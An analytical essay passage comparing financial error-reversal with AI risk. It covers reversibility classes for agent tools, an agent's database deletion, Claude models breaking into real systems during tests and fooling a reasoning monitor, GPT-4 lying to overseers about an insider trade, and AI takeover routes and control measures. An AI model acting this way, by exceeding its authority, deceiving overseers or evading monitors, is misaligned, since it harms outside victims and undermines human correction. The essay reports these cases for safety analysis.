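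*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes and lists settled payments as irreversible. That is too strict, since a cardholder can dispute a settled payment and Citibank eventually won the right to recover the money it had wired to Revlon's lenders. But Zhai, Li and Wang are right that a more capable AI model can't recover a payment that is permanently lost. The designers of an agent's tools have to add ways to undo its actions or delay the steps that nobody can undo.

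Whether deleted data can be recovered depends largely on where the backups are. In April 2026 an AI agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, tried to fix a credentials problem by deleting a storage volume. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its recent backups, which were on the same volume. The newest remaining backup was three months old, so PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Within days the cloud provider, Railway, recovered the data, apparently in full. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway then broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

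Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work. If the raw footage survives, editors can cut the season again, though this would take time and money. But an astronomer who lost the only measurements of an eclipse would be unable to take them again.

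### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose labelling each of an agent's tools in advance by how far someone could undo its effects:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, existing authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
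| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act alone |

They drafted labels for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (57 per cent) in R4 and only 31 in R1. Sufi, a co-author, then reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed. He agreed with 75 of the draft labels and rated 67 tools as harder to undo. Only two of the 148 ended up in R1. Because only one person did this review, it shows how much the labels depend on judgement rather than how many tools are irreversible.

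Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the harm. Zhai and colleagues class a sent e-mail as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4 because the recipient may already have read it. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but does little for a leaked medical record.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an action work:

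- Files: an agent edited a file and a second person edited it afterwards. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A program that merged the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a human when they were on the same line.
- Databases: an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state and destroyed the new row.
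- Version control: programmers use Git to record changes to code and merge different people's versions. When an agent committed a change in the middle of a merge, the documented undo command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.
- Browsers: reopening a closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

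The file and database tests illustrate Gray's point that other people may already have relied on a committed change. They also show that comparing the result with the starting state is a poor test of recovery, since the database passed that comparison even though the new row was missing. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command isn't enough reason to let an agent act alone. They chose the tests to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't indicate how often recovery fails in ordinary use.

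### Claude's break-ins during tests

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The damage included several kinds of harm, some much easier to repair than others:

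| What Claude did | Possible repair | What the repair leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software | PyPI removed it within about an hour | 15 machines had already run it |
| Took passwords and access keys | The owners can replace them | Anything Claude read or changed while they worked |
| Downloaded users' e-mail addresses and chat histories | Anthropic can delete its copies | Users' private messages have left the company |
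| Deleted a user's account | The company can restore it from a backup | The account's data, if there is no backup |
| Installed a remote-control script and loosened security settings | The owners can remove the script and reset the settings | Any change that nobody finds |

The conditions for recovery were better than after an ordinary burglary, because Anthropic is a known company that wants to cooperate and it had transcripts of everything the models did. It believes that all 15 machines belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. Even so, one of those firms leaked its credentials to Claude, which used them to get into the firm's live database.

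Detection was much worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April, but the company found them only in late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could reach by then had noticed nothing. That search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was found in August, and even a complete record is of limited use for undoing harm when nobody reads it for seven months.

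One of the models also misjudged whether its own actions were reversible. It reasoned that taking over some exposed cloud infrastructure would be harmless and reversible, and Anthropic found signs that it was rationalising to continue its task. This supports assigning reversibility classes in advance, as Waghmare and Sufi do, instead of letting an agent assign them during a task.

### Published knowledge and released weights

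On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

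The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so the companies can control only who knows about them. Keeping a method secret for now has option value, because they can publish it later but can't make it secret again once they do. Secrecy may not work for long, since the companies expect that adversaries could make similar discoveries.

Publishing an attack does little harm if nobody relies on the system it breaks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

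Organisations can restore much of the lost protection by switching to newer cryptography based on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. But the switch can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. A spy who recorded encrypted messages in 2025 can keep them until he learns how to read them.

A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Once the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the weights but could not delete the copies people had already made.

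Releasing a model's weights isn't necessarily harmful, and many people use them for research or to build products, but the developer can't take them back. If someone later finds that the model can help make a weapon, the developer can fix the next version, but the old one stays in circulation.

### Deaths from an engineered pathogen

A pathogen also makes copies that nobody can recall. If people are infectious before they feel ill, the first patients may have infected many others by the time a doctor identifies the disease. Quarantine and vaccines can then prevent further deaths.

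Nobody can revive or compensate the people killed in an outbreak, and a sufficiently deadly one would also be uninsurable. Governments could still support the victims' families, and most societies would probably recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, yet governments kept working and the world's population soon grew again. An engineered pathogen could be much deadlier, and if it killed enough of the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies, the institutions needed for recovery might fail.

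### Loss of human control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they can't stop or correct it. The loss of control can be brief and limited. In Anthropic's four incidents nobody was watching, and three of them ended for reasons unrelated to the harm. One session timed out while Claude was preparing a second malicious package, another used up its computing allowance, and in a third the victim's server stopped responding. In the fourth, the model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped in 5.5 per cent of the reruns.

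Anthropic could investigate afterwards because the models had not interfered with its records or its staff. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. A lasting loss of control would be much harder to correct, because the system might disable the institution responsible for correcting it. The other conditions would then tend to fail as well:

- The system could alter the logs that investigators rely on.
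- It could mislead the people or programs that monitor it.
- It could keep money, computers or copies of itself where no court could reach them.

A model can mislead a monitor without planning to. Anthropic tested whether a monitoring program that reads models' reasoning would have caught the malicious package. The program flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation were persuasive. When the reasoning was removed, the program flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

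The PocketOS deletion is a small example of the same weakness. The company's recent backups were useless because one command could destroy them along with the live data. The company got its data back because Railway could recover it independently of the agent. Recovery after a loss of control would likewise depend on a capable institution remaining beyond the AI system's reach, with its own computers, records and power supply. Without one, people would regain control only if the system chose to return it.

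### Harms that add up

Labelling each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination. Reading a customer file changes nothing, and neither does opening a web page. But an agent that does both can send the customer's details to a thief in the web address it requests.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that takes account of this. They used recordings of agents under attack, including 29 cases in which they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule that required approval before any change would have applied in 18 of them. The guard also required approval before an agent contacted an unapproved site after reading data, and it covered all 29. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simple rule. The whole improvement came from treating web pages as a possible leak, so it may not extend to other kinds of attack.

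Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a similar problem for whole societies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

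Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. A government that has lost the public's trust, for instance, will struggle to organise help for the unemployed.

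Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses five in each incident, and regains four before the next. Judged separately, each incident is 80 per cent recoverable. After 60 incidents the society has 40 points left, and a shock of 50 points, which it could have survived at the start, destroys it. A reconciliation tolerance can hide many small errors in the same way.

The result depends on the one point in five that the society fails to regain after each incident. If it regained all five, it could go through any number of incidents without getting weaker, and might even get stronger if it learned from them. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't try to estimate how much damage would be too much. But it does show that the total harm can be irreversible even if society recovers from most of the damage each incident causes.

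### Catastrophic harm that people can recover from

A harm's size doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Paxos could undo its $300 trillion mistake, but nobody can restore a lost photograph if it was the only copy. Waghmare and Sufi warn that their classes don't measure how serious a harm is, and their R4 also contains minor actions, such as posting a public message that the author later regrets.

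Many severe AI harms would be partly recoverable. If an AI-assisted attack cut off a country's electricity for a week, it could cost billions and kill hospital patients. Engineers could restore the power, and the government could compensate businesses. The deaths would be permanent, as they were in the Second World War, even though Germany and Japan rebuilt their economies within a few decades.

The fourth premise of the argument from finance, that catastrophic AI harm would not meet the conditions for undoing, is therefore too broad. It is true of extinction and permanent loss of control. In a pandemic or blackout, it is true of the deaths but much less true of the economic damage.

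Most of the AI harms described here could be partly repaired, but they are a handful of reported cases and so are weak evidence of how often people recover. They also happened while companies, courts and governments were working normally. For example, Railway could restore PocketOS's database because Railway itself was still operating.

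## Whether finance's record is evidence about AI catastrophe

Finance's record could be evidence about AI catastrophe even though nobody could undo one. Testing, price bands and transaction limits prevent losses, including those nobody could reverse, and AI developers might use similar methods. The claim that finance's record doesn't apply to AI therefore needs more support than irreversibility. It depends on whether AI developers have the same reasons to prevent failures as banks do, and whether small failures can teach them enough to avoid a catastrophic one.

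### The case for transfer

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people control.

They argue that companies have good reasons to control the AI they use, because too many mistakes are bad for business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. If a company's accidents can harm other people without the company bearing the loss, regulators have to make it pay. The SEC left Knight Capital with its losses for the same reason.

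Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly for important decisions. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. An organisation will normally try a new system on less important tasks first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before trusting it with anything dangerous. They also count existing financial controls among the layers of protection against an AI system that acts against its user's intent.

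The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas wrote in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* (2024) that bugs in ordinary software have done far more damage than AI has. He thinks regulators should address specific problems, as they do with software in aircraft and medical devices, instead of regulating AI as a whole. He also lists past fears about technology that proved wrong, including a belief that train passengers' bodies would melt at 50 miles an hour.

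Total damage is a poor measure of whether ordinary software or AI is more dangerous, because people have used ordinary software for much longer and in far more places. Past false alarms about technology are also weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a technology that had killed everyone.

The argument from incentives is stronger, but it works best for losses a company can cover. In the model of precaution, a firm that can't recover its losses spends heavily on prevention only if it bears those losses itself. An AI developer can't lose more than it owns, however many people its system harms.

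Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They accept that a company could be so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere. The company's bankruptcy would come too late to help anyone. They also leave out military AI and say they are describing the median outcome, so their essay is less reassuring about rare disasters than about ordinary accidents.

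### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and keep working, rather than relying only on careful companies. They prefer resilience to precaution because they think nobody can establish most of AI's risks before people use it.

They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press;
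- building knowledge and expertise, for example by funding research on risks and requiring developers to be transparent;
- setting up early warnings, incident reports and defences against known dangers;
- spreading power by promoting competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

They say the first three groups would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Spreading power could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

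In May 2026 they defended this policy in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the history of computer security. When malicious programs called worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved their operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid people to report them, and governments didn't ban computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have benefited because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

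The alternative is to restrict who can obtain powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would delay access by at most a few months, because the techniques are widely known, and could suddenly stop working if a breakthrough made training cheap. They would rather block attacks at later stages. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are buying, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

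The 2026 essay also concedes two points that weaken the case for applying finance's record to AI: organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't hold attackers back, and the transition won't be smooth by default. The internet's transition wasn't smooth either. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds brought down major websites before defences caught up.

Society could tolerate learning from those attacks because the websites were restored. Even if defenders learned from an engineered pandemic in the same way, they could not undo the deaths from the first outbreak. Resilience could still save many other people, so it is a good reason to expect recovery from some disasters, but it doesn't help with a disaster that nobody survives.

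### Criticism of the "normal technology" view

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a program that predicts infections, but its doctors can ask a chatbot today. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. AI companies also adopt their own new models quickly and face little regulation.

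A US broker, however willing to take risks, can't legally send orders to an exchange without the controls that the Market Access Rule requires. Doctors don't have to go through any comparable controls to use a chatbot, which is an important difference from finance.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary defences would work against an extremely capable AI system. Such defences work against most criminals because a criminal has limited resources and the police may eventually catch him. An intelligence agency faces stronger enemies, so it checks that its employees aren't spies as well as protecting its computers. The project accepts that controls are valuable while AI systems are close to human ability, and that they may give people time to make later systems trustworthy.

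Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project also criticises this category, comparing it with early 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. Uncertainty was a poor reason to act as if the virus were safe. The comparison is limited because people had seen pandemics before and nobody has seen an AI system take over the world, but it does show that a risk can be real before there is evidence to prove it.

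*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that adoption may be slow but attributes this to institutions rather than to AI. It argues that a gradual change can still be unprecedented, and uses chess as an example. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for two decades that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner no longer added anything.

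Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a special case because it depends so much on speed, and that people with AI tools will keep up with AI in most other work. If they are wrong, human supervisors may be unable to judge whether an AI system's decision is a mistake. This is less of a problem in finance, because anyone who knows the customer sent $60 can see that $6,000 is wrong.

### The first critical try

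In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people can't rely on trial and error to manage existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. People usually manage danger by fixing what went wrong after a failure. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to do that, so they have to act before the first one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this to AI in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster. He argues that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He doesn't think the problem is impossible. If people could retry after every failure, he would expect them to find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

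Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems. But he argues that they can't train an AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He and Nate Soares made this gap between safe and dangerous conditions central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

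In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates this argument into parts. Irreversibility makes a failure worse without making it more probable. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned, but drinking water isn't dangerous, because poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith's main worry is that developers may not be able to practise on AI in this way.

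He also asks whether there has to be a critical try at all. It would come when AI systems were first able to kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and he distinguishes four ways this could happen:

| What could disempower humanity | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | Keep every system weak compared with the rest of the world |
| Several systems working together | Stop them from coordinating |
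| Several systems seizing power separately within a short time | Very difficult, because no coordination is needed |
| Several systems seizing power separately over a long time | Correct each case before the next |

Keeping every AI system weak is like setting a transaction limit, since it limits the damage a system can do even if its goals are wrong. But people might need other AI systems to restrain a powerful one, and those systems could join it.

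Separate programs in finance have already combined to cause damage that nobody planned. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes the crash of 1987, when trading programs responded to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further. Share prices fell 23 per cent in one day. Testing one program alone wouldn't have shown this danger.

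*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98 per cent likely.

### Whether small failures teach enough

Financial firms can learn from small failures because the same bug often causes both small and large losses. If a program sends a duplicate payment of $75, fixing the bug also prevents a duplicate payment of $75 million. But firms sometimes fail to learn, as Knight Capital did after its smaller loss in 2011.

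AI developers can learn from small failures too. For example, Anthropic used Claude's break-ins to test its newer monitors. But the next failure may have a different cause, and a test can leave out the conditions that matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an ordinary example. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This input helped the tool pass tests on old records, but was useless for warning a doctor who hadn't yet recognised the disease. Researchers found the flaw only by looking at real patients.

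Repairing each failure may also leave the underlying problem in place. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO beat every human competitor in a naval war game, partly by sinking its own slow ships so that the rest of its fleet could move faster. Danielsson and Uthemann report that the organisers changed the rules in response to each of its three victories, but stopped it only by telling Lenat that he and his program weren't welcome.

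Yudkowsky expects similar trouble with powerful AI. A problem that developers have fixed may return in a more capable system, and some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous. A weak model has no realistic chance of replacing its programmers, so developers can learn little from its good behaviour about what a stronger one would do with that chance. They could imitate the situation in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee the problem and make the imitation convincing.

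Deception makes tests even less informative. In an experiment that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, researchers told the AI model GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip about a share. It traded on the tip and lied to its overseers about it. This small failure was useful because the researchers knew about the tip and could recognise the lie. A system that can tell when it is being tested might hide such behaviour during tests, so researchers would not find it.

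Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and a 10 per cent chance of having an ordinary fault that appears in one test in 100. There is also a 10 per cent chance that it is deceptive and would cause harm outside the tests. The model then passes 500 independent tests:

| Type of model | Chance before testing | After 500 passes, if a deceptive model never slips | After 500 passes, if it slips once in 200 tests |
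|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 88.8% | 98.9% |
| Ordinary fault | 10% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 11.1% | 1.0% |

Passing all the tests almost rules out the ordinary fault. It slightly raises the probability of a deceptive model that never makes mistakes, because fewer other explanations remain. But a deceptive model that occasionally makes mistakes would probably fail at least one test.

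Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which gives them an advantage over someone trying to catch a human liar, and that better AI also improves detection. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is also optimistic, and proposes safeguards that would let developers change course after building, or even releasing, a misaligned model. This is close to how banks find and reverse errors, but it works only while developers can detect the problem and the model can't stop them from fixing it.

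Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but his essay is titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Both views can be true if future systems will be harder to test. Small failures are therefore useful evidence about AI, but that evidence weakens as systems get better at recognising tests and gain new abilities.

### Whether safety work could make failure worse

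Preventing small failures might even do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. The philosophers conclude that it would be wrong to give it to her.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

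1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that nobody should do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

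The first premise is the easiest to challenge. Suppose AI's power doubles every year for a fixed period, and the damage from a first failure doubles with it, starting at 2 units in the first year. Without extra safety work there is a 20 per cent chance of failure each year, and with it there is a 2 per cent chance. The expected damage from the first failure is then:

| Assumption | Without extra safety work | With extra safety work |
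|---|---|---|
| Power grows for 10 years | 73 | 35 |
| Power grows for 15 years | 768 | 1,008 |
| Power grows for 15 years, but damage can't exceed 1,000 | 144 | 113 |

Over 10 years, safety work reduces the chance of any failure from 89 to 18 per cent and roughly halves the expected damage. Over 15 years, it increases the expected damage, because a late failure is so large. Safety work helps again if damage has a ceiling. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that extinction may not be that ceiling, because AI could do something even worse, such as torturing people forever.

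They also doubt the reply that safety might improve faster than danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and near-perfection gets harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, one bad period could be enough for a catastrophe. They are similarly doubtful that the damage could be limited afterwards, since some harms, such as deaths, can't be reversed, and others are much harder to undo than to cause, just as smoothing out ripples in a pond takes far more precision than throwing the stone that made them.

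Their answer to the point about learning from failure is less convincing. They say that if safety work is harmful on one climb, the same reasoning makes it harmful on every climb. But a climber who learns from her first fall may not fall on the second. They also say that lessons may spread too slowly to keep up with AI, which is a better objection, though it depends on how fast AI improves.

A reader on LessWrong noted that *AI Safety* overlooks a central safety proposal, pausing AI development. A pause would stop AI from gaining power instead of helping it gain more, and so would a strict limit on what an AI system may do. The paper's argument is more troubling for measures that make AI appear reliable enough to be given more power.

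### When mistakes would be catastrophic

Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, warn that a financial authority may eventually depend on an AI system that it doesn't understand and can't safely switch off. In their account, AI performs well on simple tasks with plenty of data, so people trust it with harder tasks to which it is less suited.

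They propose six questions to ask before using AI for a task:

1. Does it have enough data?
2. Are the rules fixed?
3. Can people give it clear objectives?
4. Can the authority it works for decide alone?
5. Is it clear who is responsible for mistakes?
6. Would mistakes be catastrophic?

Their answers vary greatly from task to task:

| Task | Data | Objectives | Consequences of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
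| Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Risk management at individual firms | Ample | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Global financial crisis | Very rare or unavailable | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

The last question is a useful test for any automated decision, but it shouldn't be used alone, because a catastrophic mistake might be extremely unlikely, as with poison in a bottle of water. In this table, though, the cases with the worst consequences also have the least data, so regulators know least about how reliable AI is in those cases.

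The table also shows that finance has separate records for routine errors and systemic crises. Banks process payments every day and can learn from thousands of similar errors. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last in important details. Before 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for the complex loan-based securities at the centre of the crisis. Long experience in correcting payments didn't help regulators foresee the crisis.

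If finance's everyday record is poor evidence about financial crises, it should be even weaker evidence about AI catastrophe. The comparison isn't exact, because financial crises mostly come from bad lending and too much debt rather than software errors. Governments also survived the 2008 crisis and learned from it, for example by requiring firms to report more of their trades, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

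### Why average error rates mislead

Average error rates are useful when errors happen roughly at random. Suppose an AI agent at a bank makes a mistake in one action out of 1,000, and one mistake in 10,000 destroys irreplaceable records. The bank can expect to lose such records once every 10 million actions.

This calculation fails if the agent is trying to destroy the records, or if an attacker has taken control of it. The agent could behave perfectly for years and then choose an action that nobody can undo, much as a thief looks for the least reversible way to move stolen money. The bank could not predict this from the agent's error rate, which measures only how often it makes mistakes.

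Danielsson and Uthemann also note that a system trying to escape control needs only one loophole, while its supervisors have to watch all of them. They expect more powerful AI to make regulators' work harder for this reason, even though regulators can use it too.

An AI system can favour irreversible actions without intending harm. If its only goal is to finish a task quickly, it may delete a backup to save time or override a warning that is in its way. Its errors would then cluster where the safeguards are. Finance's average recovery rate is good evidence about AI systems that make ordinary mistakes in similar work, but weak evidence about systems whose goals lead them towards irreversible actions.

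### Controls that could carry over

Some financial controls don't depend on undoing anything. AI developers could adopt versions of them, though each has requirements that are easier to meet in finance.

Of finance's controls, limits carry over to AI most directly. A developer can restrict an AI agent's spending, computing power, number of copies and access to other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access it needs for its task, a standard rule in computer security. As in finance, the agent must be unable to change its own limits, and the worst outcome those limits allow must be survivable. Harm is harder to measure for AI, which has no unit as good as the dollars banks use. Counting messages would not work, because one short message could explain how to make a weapon while a million others do no damage.

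Independent records would help people find out what an AI system has done. Developers would have to keep the logs on computers that the system can't reach, and somebody would have to read them promptly. The monitor that checks the logs should have different weaknesses from the system it watches. Asking a second copy of the same model to approve the first copy's work is like checking a ledger against a bank statement copied from that ledger. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that banks and their regulators may buy AI from the same few companies and so miss the same problems. They advise regulators to use several suppliers and to choose systems that differ from those used by the firms they supervise.

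Staged exposure means releasing a new system to a few users, or for a few tasks, and expanding its role as evidence accumulates. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop partly because safety limited how far each stage could go beyond the last. An early stage is useful only if the danger appears during it and stays contained, which isn't guaranteed if an AI system can recognise a trial or copy itself elsewhere. Developers also need to be able to return to the previous stage, which means keeping enough people who can still do the work without AI.

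Reserves absorb losses that the other controls fail to prevent. Banks hold capital, and AI companies could hold money or insurance to pay for fraud and deleted data. A disaster that disrupts hospitals or electricity requires physical reserves, such as vaccines, food, spare generators and staff who can work by hand. These must be out of reach of the failure they cover, since a backup power station is little use if the AI system that caused the outage also controls it.

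Limits are the most promising of these controls for the most severe risks, because they can work before anyone has noticed a problem. This holds only if an AI system can still be useful within limits that keep any harm survivable. Reserves can help a society recover from a pandemic or a long blackout, but not from extinction.
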